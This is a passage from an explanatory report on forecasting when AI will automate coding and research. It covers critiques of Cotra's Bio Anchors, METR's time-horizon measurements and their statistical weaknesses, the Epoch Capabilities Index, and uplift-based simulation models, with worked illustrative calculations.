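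The post supported this with five projects that such computers would allow. One would train a game-playing AI with a network the size of a human brain on tens of thousands of video games. Another would start from a rough scan of a human brain, fill in the missing details at random, and search through many variations for one that worked. The researcher Rohin Shah objected that the same method should already have produced a working simulation of a worm with 302 neurons, at a cost of about $3. Kokotajlo replied that worms are harder to simulate per neuron than humans because a worm's genes can specify each neuron individually. Shah remained mostly unconvinced, and neither wanted to read the worm literature to settle the question.

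Kokotajlo also calculated the effect of this disagreement. Raising the probability below 10³⁵ FLOP from 50% to 80%, without changing the distribution's shape below that point, multiplies every cumulative probability up to there by 1.6. Cotra's 30% chance by a little after 2040 becomes 48%, which moves the median about ten years earlier without any change in the speed of progress.

### What the report got wrong

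The larger error was in how fast effective compute would grow. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander compared the report's inputs with what had since happened. Cotra's forecasts of spending and the price of computation were close, but effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, where Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold. The main reason was that algorithms had become about three times as efficient each year, and Cotra had allowed for only about 1.3 times.

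On a scale of doublings this is 3.4 a year instead of about 1.9, a difference much like the one between the two speeds in the earlier table. At 10.7-fold a year, it takes about 12 years to cross the twelve orders of magnitude between GPT-3 and 10³⁵ FLOP. At 3.6-fold it takes almost 22, and Cotra's median was later still because the report expected growth to slow after 2025. (The crossing times are illustrative calculations.)

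Cotra based the figure for algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a well-known 2012 system, halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers improve faster on a narrow benchmark they can optimise directly than on something so broad. Later research suggested adjusting towards a faster rate instead, because progress looks much slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and matching AlexNet was an easy task. Cotra acknowledged that this part of the model had received the least time.

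Alexander calls the outcome encouraging for forecasting, because correcting this one input brings the estimate close to current ones. In support, he cites a 2025 update of Davidson's follow-up model by John Crox, which puts AGI at around 2030. Faster growth alone moves the model's date only from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change comes from lowering the threshold, on the grounds that AI could already do a few percent of AI research tasks in 2024. So the evidence since 2020 has changed both g and f, and both changes have made the forecast date earlier.

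Other critics had rejected the method itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes Bio Anchors as the most rigorous approach of its kind, but reports the objections that the brain's computation may have little to do with what an AI needs, and that a breakthrough could make the estimates obsolete. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, expected such a new paradigm. As of Alexander's review in February 2026, none had arrived, and more computation had kept improving AI predictably. Yudkowsky had also thought, correctly, that Cotra's dates were too late.

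The strange anchors mattered less than they seemed to. According to Alexander, the highest and lowest roughly cancel, and keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the result. This somewhat supports the median, but not the near-term probabilities, which depend on the lower end of the distribution and on the speed. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had pointed out that the model treated important variables, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, as single numbers with no uncertainty. This made it too confident, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

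Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had defended a more modest use of the report in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms but still found the method useful for setting limits. Training one enormous model with 2020 algorithms is a brute-force route to transformative AI, so the date when somebody could afford it is a rough latest date for transformative AI, and an easier route would make it arrive sooner. But a rough latest date does little to constrain next year's probability, which a yearly forecast needs.

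*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, still takes its central training requirement of 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP from Cotra's report, with a range from 10³³ to 10⁴¹. As an illustration, the original anchors can be combined with the faster growth of 10.7-fold a year. Effective compute then rises from about 10²³ FLOP in 2020 to about 10²⁹ in late 2026, already past the median of the lifetime anchor. If that pace holds, it reaches the short-horizon median in late 2029 and the medium-horizon median in early 2032. The anchors whose medians lie in that stretch carry more than half the total weight, so the distribution that once gave about 1% a year for the early 2030s would now rise most steeply there.

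## How fast are AI capabilities improving, and how well is that measured?

Effective compute describes what goes into training an AI. Forecasters mostly measure what the trained AI can do with either METR's time horizon or the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The time horizon is the length of task an AI can handle. The ECI combines scores from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, into one number. Either measure can serve as the capability c in the threshold model, and the speed g is its growth per year.

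### From tasks to a time horizon

An AI's time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert would need. METR uses human time because it predicts well which tasks an AI can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which METR published when the method was new, suggested that this was because AIs seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single step.

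From January 2026, METR's test suite had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take a person anywhere from about a second up to 30 hours. In a typical task, the AI has to write a working function or train a classifier, and a program marks the result as a pass or a fail.

To time the tasks, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do them as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. For some tasks, everyone who tried failed, or nobody tried. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that METR had no valid timing for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

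Each AI then attempts every task several times, usually six to eight. METR fits a curve to the passes and fails:

log[p/(1 − p)] = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the AI's chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes, and p/(1 − p) is the odds of success. The number α reflects the AI's ability, and β is how much the natural logarithm of the odds falls each time the task doubles in length. At p = 50% the odds are 1 and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. At p = 80% the odds are 4 and their logarithm is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β).

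According to METR, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. For illustration, these two horizons imply a β of about 0.41 and an α of about 3.9. With these values, the curve implies that Opus 4.6 has a 98% chance of completing a one-minute task, a 66% chance for a four-hour task and a 40% chance for a 24-hour task.

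On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR corrects some common misreadings of the time horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works. AIs are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR timed people who had never seen the project before, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours, and an experienced colleague would probably need less. A 50% success rate also doesn't mean that the AI has an even chance on every task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and among tasks of about that length it always passed a third, always failed a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

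### The trend and where the tasks run out

METR's 2025 paper found that the 50% horizon of the best AIs had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the task suite from 170 to 228 tasks, more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 AIs. The doubling time depends on the years and tasks used. The brackets give 95% intervals.

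| AIs released | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figure of four months that people often quote is therefore the trend since 2023. Since 2024 the doubling time has been closer to three months. (For AIs from before 2023, the revised column reuses the old estimates.)

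Most of the AIs in the two columns are the same, but changing the tasks made progress since 2023 look about 20% faster. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the one for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR considers the revised suite better but thinks its mix of difficulty is slightly different. The revision also made the evidence that progress has sped up much clearer, because the interval for the period since 2023 includes the long-run figure of 196 days on the original tasks but not on the revised ones.

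METR's task suite soon became too easy to measure the newest models reliably. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, from March 2026, Cotra gave a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview followed in April and reached at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added an early version of that model to its results in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

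That interval is too wide to determine how fast horizons are growing. Starting from five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, the horizon would reach 8 hours by early April 2026 with a doubling time of 196 days, 10 hours with 131 days, and 14 hours with 89 days. The 8-hour projection is just below the interval for Mythos Preview, and the other two are inside it.

### METR's measurements since May 2026

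In June 2026, METR ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR judged the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend capability advancement", and Anthropic privately supplied a little evidence that supported this judgment. The model still sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task.

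By September METR was relying mainly on information from the developer. For Claude Mythos 5.1, it used Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, and added a few tests of its own. One was a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Based largely on a strong result in that contest and information from Anthropic, METR concluded in late September that Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, and it published this assessment in November. These judgements are competent, but a forecaster can't calculate a doubling time from them.

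METR then measured AI capabilities again, using a new set of tasks. In the update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that the new set includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and that some AI capabilities are still growing exponentially.

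The update also tested judgement. METR asked AIs to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. AIs also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. Two ratings are too few to show a trend, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to stay hard to establish.

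### How precise is one AI's horizon?

METR's own staff have published some of the most useful criticism. Thomas Kwa, a main author on the 2025 paper, wrote a note on its limitations in January 2026. METR had just estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and he saw little point in asking whether a new model was 10% or 20% better than the last one.

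In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had inflated some of these figures. Its fitting procedure penalized steep curves, which made every curve a little too flat. A strong AI passes nearly all the short tasks, so its curve falls to 50% near the longest tasks in the suite, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

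Alexander Barry, who described the correction for METR, then looked for other choices that might matter. Opus 4.6 fails a few tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. When Barry changed all those failures to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve gives a strong AI almost no chance of failing a trivial task, so a few such failures flatten the whole curve, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks.

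Human timings are another source of error. Barry estimated that four in five individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and four in five expert estimates are within a factor of four. So the longest recorded times are probably overestimates, just as the highest scorers on a noisy exam were probably lucky. This inflates the measured horizons of the strongest AIs.

METR also leaves out failed human attempts, which has the opposite effect. If someone gives up after ten hours, the task probably takes longer than ten hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (November 2026), the pseudonymous researcher ErnestScribbler found that counting failed attempts raises the horizons substantially.

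| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Use another reasonable success curve | Up to 35% lower for recent AIs | Barry |
| Drop the tasks that are public | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for others | Barry |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent AIs | Barry |
| Correct for noisy human times | About 30% lower for the best AIs, but anywhere from 0 to 60% | Barry |
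| Count failed human attempts | 28–47% higher | ErnestScribbler |

Almost all of the 40% drop for Opus 4.6 came from a few public AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Barry found no sign that the model had memorised them. More likely, Opus 4.6 is very good at that kind of task, and the suite is so small that a few tasks can change the result by hours. Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. Most of the other changes left the estimates within METR's published intervals.

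### Why the doubling time is more reliable

An error that multiplies the time humans take on every task by the same factor changes every time horizon by that factor but does not change the doubling time. Other errors partly cancel over a long enough period. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

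This is also the main point of METR's reply to its critics. Kwa argues that the important numbers are the trend's long-run slope and the date when it reaches a one-month horizon (167 working hours), which the 2025 paper put at 2030. Horizons have grown so much since 2019 that it hardly matters whether GPT-2 could do half-second tasks or three-second ones. Kwa says METR did only as much work as it needed to establish the slope, because writing tasks and paying people to do them was so expensive.

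The reply is weaker for the recent trend, which covers a smaller range. A calculation using only the first and last points of each period illustrates this. Between GPT-2 in February 2019, at roughly two seconds, and Opus 4.5 in November 2025, at 320 minutes, the horizon doubled about 13 times, or once every 6.1 months. If the 320-minute estimate is wrong by a factor of two, the doubling time is between 5.7 and 6.6 months. Between the November 2023 version of GPT-4, at 3.6 minutes, and Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about 6.5 times, or once every 3.7 months. With the same error, this doubling time is between 3.2 and 4.4 months.

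METR's estimates of how long the longest tasks take could realistically be off by a factor of two. It had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's, has pointed out that if METR systematically misjudges the length of the long tasks, it could also be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

METR may also have given its harder tasks to better engineers, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not test. If so, those tasks would look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional, and METR would have underestimated the horizons of the best AIs and overestimated the doubling time.

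### Does the method produce the straight line?

On METR's chart, which has a logarithmic vertical axis, the best AIs fall close to a straight line. Some readers suspect that this line is largely an artifact of the logistic curve.

The curve fitting can't produce the trend over time in any simple way, because METR fits each AI's curve from that AI's passes and fails alone. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR uses release dates only when it draws the chart. A commenter on the forum post *How to game the METR plot* also points out that every AI goes from passing nearly everything to failing nearly everything over some range of task lengths, and any sensible method will put the 50% point near the middle of that range.

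*Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, an independent reanalysis of 18 AIs, drops the logistic curve and assumes only that success becomes no more likely as tasks get longer. Its estimate of the doubling time is still about four months.

The same commenter thought the logarithmic scale was the more suspicious choice. It seems circular to assume that ability is best measured in doublings of task length and then conclude from that measure that ability grows steadily. Going from one minute to two may not be as big an improvement as going from ten hours to twenty.

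Nguyen and Fithian tested this with the results of 26 AIs. They replaced the straight-line relation between log₂(t) and difficulty with a flexible rising curve shared by all the AIs. They also used data on which AIs solved each task to estimate how hard it is for AIs, so that they could compare this difficulty with human time. To check the new models, they hid some families of tasks and predicted the results on them. On average, their models did better than the logistic version on all twelve measures.

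For most of the range, a task's difficulty for an AI rises roughly with the logarithm of the time it takes a person, which supports METR's choice of scale. But between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rises. So going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart.

For AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which are mostly from the GPT-4 era, the new estimates differ a lot from the old, and some fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AIs, the old and new estimates are nearly the same. The trend since 2023 therefore starts with GPT-4, in the range where the time a human takes is the weakest guide to a task's difficulty, and ends with the long tasks, for which METR has the fewest human timings.

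Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and one of their results supports it. Their model also gives each AI an ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty back into minutes. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly match METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's line seems to follow a real improvement in ability, but the labels in minutes are wrong along part of it.

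They also warn that nobody knows the shape of the relation for tasks longer than 30 hours. AIs will seem to improve suddenly if they reach another flat stretch there, and to stall if they reach a steep one. This uncertainty affects any suite with tasks that long, including METR's new one.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a February 2026 forum post by Jonas Moss, fitted four reasonable growth curves to the revised data. All four fitted the past about equally well but predicted very different futures, so the past trend alone doesn't determine the future one. METR had found that exponential growth fitted the AIs of 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight-line increase or a hyperbolic curve, which speeds up towards infinity at a fixed date. However, that comparison ended before most of the apparent acceleration.

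### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The time horizon depends on one organisation's tasks, nearly all of them about software. Epoch AI's index uses many benchmarks, so the quirks of any one affect it less. It uses item response theory, which examiners also use to compare students who sat different exams. This method estimates the difficulty of every benchmark and the ability of every AI together, from the pattern of scores. Scores from AIs that have taken both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one put the two on the same scale, so the index can keep rising after the best AIs reach full marks on the old one.

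The score's disadvantage, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, is that it has no meaning outside its own scale, unlike a measure in hours of human work. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) 150. Since the spring of 2024, the best score has risen by about 15 points a year, which is three quarters of the gap between those two models and almost twice the earlier rate.

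ECI scores can rise at a steady rate while time horizons double at a steady rate, because ECI points measure ability on the same kind of scale as α in METR's formula, where the logarithm of the horizon is α divided by β. Forecasters have estimated horizons beyond 16 hours by working out how ECI scores correspond to METR's horizons for older AIs and extending the relation to newer ones. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), reports that this method gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. Naam considers this wildly misleading because OpenAI's figure for its own staff's work is 133 times shorter, which raises the separate issue of whether benchmark tasks resemble real work. Even as a forecast of METR's results, the figure depends on the assumption that a relation measured mostly on tasks of minutes and hours also holds for tasks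 of several days.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

In August 2025, Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time of METR's time horizons at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. After METR revised its tasks, the forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* described growth as tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024.

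The usual explanation is reinforcement learning, in which a developer has an AI attempt problems and rewards it for correct answers. From 2024, developers used this to train *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. The 10x post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of the computing budget and could no longer expand so fast. As of November 2026, METR's results on tasks with checkable answers showed no clear slowdown.

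Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three of the measures it tested. All three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Another benchmark, WeirdML V2, gives AIs unusual machine-learning problems and no outside tools, a setting developers have not concentrated on. It showed no speed-up, but Epoch AI warned that it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the benchmark could easily miss a real change.

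One would expect this pattern if the speed-up is real but partly confined to work that developers can train for directly. The pattern matters for forecasting AI research parity because choosing what to investigate is a large part of research and is hard to check automatically.

Evidence from other fields is harder to interpret. In July 2025 METR estimated time horizons on nine existing benchmarks, including ones for science questions, robotics, video and self-driving. *Jolting hypothesis confirmed* (2025) quotes the median doubling time as about four months, with a range of 2.5 to 17 months. The horizons differed by more than a hundredfold between benchmarks. On many reasoning and coding tasks, AIs could do work that takes people an hour or more, but on tasks that involve operating a computer's screen, they could do only about two minutes' worth.

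One critic of METR's chart, in a reply in the newsletter Transformer, denied that these benchmarks give independent support. The critic argued that many of their human times are guesses, that their tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and that AI companies train their models to do well on all of them. For the reasons above, the guessed times mostly affect the level of the horizons. The complaint about training is more serious, because if companies train for the benchmarks, scores can rise faster than ability, and adding more benchmarks that they train for won't reveal the gap.

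WeirdML is a partial check because developers have paid it less attention. *WeirdML time horizons* reports that time horizons on this benchmark double about every five months. The human completion times it uses are weak evidence, because language models guessed them, and the guesses looked much too high for the three tasks that the author also estimated.

### How wide is the range?

The absolute horizon of any current AI is uncertain by a factor of two or more, but the rate at which horizons are growing is less uncertain. On software tasks with checkable answers, the 50% horizon has doubled about every seven months or faster since 2019, and fitting new curves or correcting for human timing doesn't change that much. Estimates of the recent doubling time on METR's tasks range from 89 to 165 days, depending on the starting year and the task suite. Nobody has a reliable doubling time for tasks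 that need judgement.

The difference between 89 and 165 days quickly becomes large. This illustrative table starts from a five-hour horizon in late November 2025 and assumes that each rate continues.

| Doubling time | Basis | Doublings per year | Horizon after one year | One-month horizon (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Revised tasks, since 2024 | 4.1 | 86 hours | February 2027 |
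| 131 days | Revised tasks, since 2023 | 2.8 | 34 hours | September 2027 |
| 165 days | Original tasks, since 2023 | 2.2 | 23 hours | March 2028 |
| 196 days | All AIs since 2019 | 1.9 | 18 hours | August 2028 |

Even in the table's slowest row, AIs reach a one-month horizon well before the 2030 date in METR's 2025 paper, because the AIs of 2025 were already ahead of the old trend at the table's start date.

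The ECI-based estimate supports the faster rows. It puts the best AIs' 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026, and a 50% horizon is always longer than an 80% one. Doubling every 131 days would have brought the 50% horizon to only about 22 hours by then. If the conversion from ECI scores is reliable for horizons that long, the three slower rows are all too slow.

The fastest recent estimate has almost twice as many doublings per year as the slowest. In the earlier threshold example, a difference of that size changed the yearly probability in the fourth year from 48% to 8%.

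## How is a capability trend turned into a probability for each year?

Extending a trend to a threshold gives a single date. To get a probability for each year, a forecaster also has to set a range for the trend and for the threshold, calculate the arrival date for many combinations, and find the share of those dates that falls in each year.

One detailed example is the AI Futures Project's August 2026 model, which forecasts when AI will reach Automated Coder, the point at which the leading company would rather lose its human coders than its AI. Earlier versions measured progress by METR's time horizon, but the August version relies mostly on coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it.

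### A forecast from three numbers

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* includes a version simple enough to work out by hand. In this version, (uplift − 1) grows exponentially, because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. The inputs are today's uplift, the doubling time of (uplift − 1), and the uplift at which Automated Coder arrives. Kokotajlo's medians for these were 2x, 5 months and 20x.

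So (uplift − 1) has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings, which is about 21 months at 5 months each. Starting from mid-August 2026, it would reach 19 in May 2028.

Estimates of today's uplift conflict. A METR experiment found only 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4x in an April 2026 survey. Greenblatt's private estimate was 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole, and the figure for coding alone would presumably be higher. Kokotajlo chose a number in between.

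The doubling time comes mainly from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. This means (uplift − 1) rose twelvefold, doubling every two months. But the second survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend on the ECI. Correcting for this gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. The AI Futures Project accepts that the staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that this would distort the doubling time only if the bias had been growing.

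The two survey figures are also not quite comparable, because the first is a median among people selected for heavy use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months partly because Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, a co-author of the model, thought uplift was growing more slowly than the surveys suggested.

This table changes one number at a time. Apart from the first row, the dates are illustrative calculations.

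| Change | Doublings needed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None (Kokotajlo's medians) | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.04x | 8.9 | April 2030 |
| Uplift today is 1.2x | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 4x | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| Threshold is 32x | 5.0 | September 2028 |

Starting from an uplift of 1.2x instead of 2x adds about a year to the forecast, because (uplift − 1) is five times smaller at 1.2x and needs 2.3 more doublings to reach the threshold. Raising the threshold from 20x to 32x, the median value in the full model, adds only four months. So the forecast depends more on how much AI helps engineers today, which someone could measure, than on the threshold.

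### Why (uplift − 1) might grow exponentially

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, contains a formula that helps explain the assumption. If AI can do a fraction f of the work almost instantly and people have to do the rest, the work goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast as before. The uplift is 2x if AI can do half of the work and 20x if it can do 95%.

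In this formula, (uplift − 1) equals f/(1 − f), the odds that AI can do a randomly chosen piece of the work. Kwa assumes that f is a logistic function of the logarithm of effective compute, with the same S-shape that METR fits to success rates. The odds therefore grow exponentially with the logarithm of effective compute, so if effective compute grows at a steady rate, (uplift − 1) has a constant doubling time.

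The formula also shows a problem with the threshold. At an uplift of 20x, people still do 5% of the work, and that work would stop if the company fired them. A reader of the August post therefore objected that even a huge speed-up of human engineers is no evidence that AI can manage without them. The full model avoids this problem by letting the automated share reach 100% at a finite level of capability, because its authors expect AI to be able to do every coding task eventually. Near that level, (uplift − 1) grows faster than exponentially. Kwa instead assumes that AI approaches full automation without ever reaching it, and so forecasts the date of 99% automation.

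### From one date to a distribution

All three inputs are uncertain. To illustrate how a simulation handles that, this example gives each input three equally likely values: today's uplift is 1.2x, 2x or 4x; the doubling time is 3.5, 5 or 7 months; and the threshold is 10x, 20x or 40x. These combine into 27 possible futures, each with an arrival date. The last column adds a 20% chance that the trend stops before reaching the threshold.

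| Year | Futures in which Automated Coder arrives | Share of the 27 | Yearly probability | With a 20% chance that the trend stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 9 | 33% | 33% | 27% |
| 2028 | 11 | 41% | 61% | 44% |
| 2029 | 5 | 19% | 71% | 36% |
| 2030 | 1 | 4% | 50% | 11% |
| 2031 | 1 | 4% | 100% | 13% |

The yearly probability for 2028 is 61% because 18 futures remain at the start of that year and Automated Coder arrives in 11 of them. The probability for 2031 is 100% only because none of the 27 combinations took longer. The results for 2027 and 2028 reflect the whole range of inputs, but those for later years depend almost entirely on the slowest values the forecaster allowed and on the chance that the trend fails. A yearly probability for the 2030s from a model like this is therefore much less reliable than one for 2027.

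Real models do the same with random draws from continuous distributions, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. Kwa uses eight parameters with triangular distributions, which have a peak and fixed upper and lower limits. The AI Futures Project's model had 33 parameters when Kwa counted them, and it correlates some of them, such as the speeds at which AIs improve at coding and at *research taste*, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. If a modeller draws such parameters independently, several fast values or several slow values rarely occur together, so the resulting distribution is too narrow.

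Kwa's median date for automating 99% of AI research is in 2032. As an illustration, the middle of Kwa's ranges implies that (uplift − 1) doubles about every 9 months at current growth rates. The fastest and slowest values imply about 5 and 14 months, so Kokotajlo's 5 months is at the fast end. The comparison is rough because Kwa's figure covers all AI research work and Kokotajlo's covers only coding.

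Kwa also tested the model's parameters and found that most had modest effects. The two that delayed 99% automation the most were how much harder it gets to improve software as the easy gains run out, and how much capability has to grow for AI to automate another share of the work. In Kwa's central range, effective compute has to rise about 17-fold to take automation from 50% to 73%, though this number, like most others in the model, is an educated guess.

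### Time horizons and revenue

The full August model can use three methods to estimate the capability level of Automated Coder, at which AI could do the full range of coding tasks. The AI Futures Project calls these methods *anchors*. The rest of the model then estimates when AI will reach that level, allowing for changes in computing power, the number of researchers and how much AI speeds up research.

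The uplift anchor works much like the three-number version. Today's uplift and its doubling time set how fast the automated share of coding rises with capability. The model then calculates the capability level at which that share is large enough for Automated Coder, so it doesn't need a separate guess about the uplift at that level.

With the time-horizon anchor, forecasters extend the trend in METR's measurements to estimate when it will reach the task length an Automated Coder must handle. METR's tasks make this trend easier to measure than uplift, but nobody knows what length to choose, or whether any finite length would be enough.

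The revenue anchor is based on a past trend in which the leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. The forecaster guesses how much revenue such a company would have when it first achieved Automated Coder, then converts that into an ECI score. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected a slowdown and used median growth rates of five- to sevenfold a year. At those rates, a tenfold error in the revenue threshold moves the date by about 14 to 17 months. Revenue also depends on things other than capability, such as profit margins and the share of computing power used to serve customers.

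A forecaster can extrapolate revenue without a detailed model. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project noted that frontier AI companies were together earning about $20 billion a year, and that this revenue was growing 4.1-fold annually. At that pace it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The AI Futures Project gave this projection some weight but pointed out that every earlier technology sector with such fast growth had eventually levelled off.

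Each author weights the three anchors and mixes the simulated futures in those proportions. They give uplift the most weight because they find its threshold clearer and expect its growth to be closer to exponential. If one anchor points to 2027 and another to 2033, the mixture keeps both possibilities, whereas averaging the dates would give 2030, which neither anchor supports.

Kokotajlo had wanted to use uplift since December 2025, when the project's post said it would be a much better trend to extrapolate if there were a careful study every six months. The August estimate of the doubling time relies on staff surveys instead of such studies. Uplift therefore has a better threshold than the time horizon but worse data.

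### Moving the threshold

Setting the time-horizon threshold involves a lot of judgement. In the project's April 2026 update, Kokotajlo reduced the 80% horizon required for Automated Coder from three years to one, and the AI Futures Project gave "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6" as the reason. The update also shortened Kokotajlo's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, switched to METR's revised tasks and added newly tested models. Together these changes moved Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

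The lower threshold can explain only part of this. Going from one year to three takes log₂(3) ≈ 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new doubling time, and less if later doublings are faster.

Lifland set the requirement at 125 years, compared with Kokotajlo's one year. In a reply to a reader in the AI Futures Project comments, Lifland measured the effect of this difference by changing Kokotajlo's settings one at a time. Lengthening the doubling time from 4 to 4.5 months moved the date for Automated Coder from June to October 2028. Raising the requirement from one year to 125 then moved it to December 2029.

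Going from one year to 125 takes seven doublings, which would last 31 months at 4.5 months each. In the model they took only 14 months, because each doubling is faster than the last, so most of the distance between the two thresholds passes quickly. Forecasters who accept this acceleration can therefore disagree enormously about the threshold but only moderately about the date.

Lifland attributed the disagreement partly to reliability, because Kokotajlo thought an Automated Coder could have a lower success rate. They also measured task length differently when many people work on a task in parallel. If fifty engineers finish a task in a year, its length could be counted as one year or fifty.

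### Curves that reach infinity

On an exponential curve, every doubling takes the same time. A *superexponential* curve is any curve that grows faster than that. The timelines model published with AI 2027 used one in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

Let T be the length of the first doubling and α the fraction by which each later one shortens. The doublings take T, T(1 − α), T(1 − α)² and so on. This is a geometric series, and even infinitely many of its terms add up to a finite time:

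T + T(1 − α) + T(1 − α)² + … = T/α

The AI 2027 model set T at 4.5 months and α at 0.1, so the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. After that, the formula gives no meaningful value for the horizon.

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, pointed out that this date doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the threshold. A reader had run the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder (a milestone somewhat harder than Automated Coder) was still in 2026. The table illustrates why, using the median settings and leaving out any speed-up from AI doing research. The model's two main forecasters used the thresholds of 1.5 months and 10 years.

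| Starting horizon and threshold | Doublings needed | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
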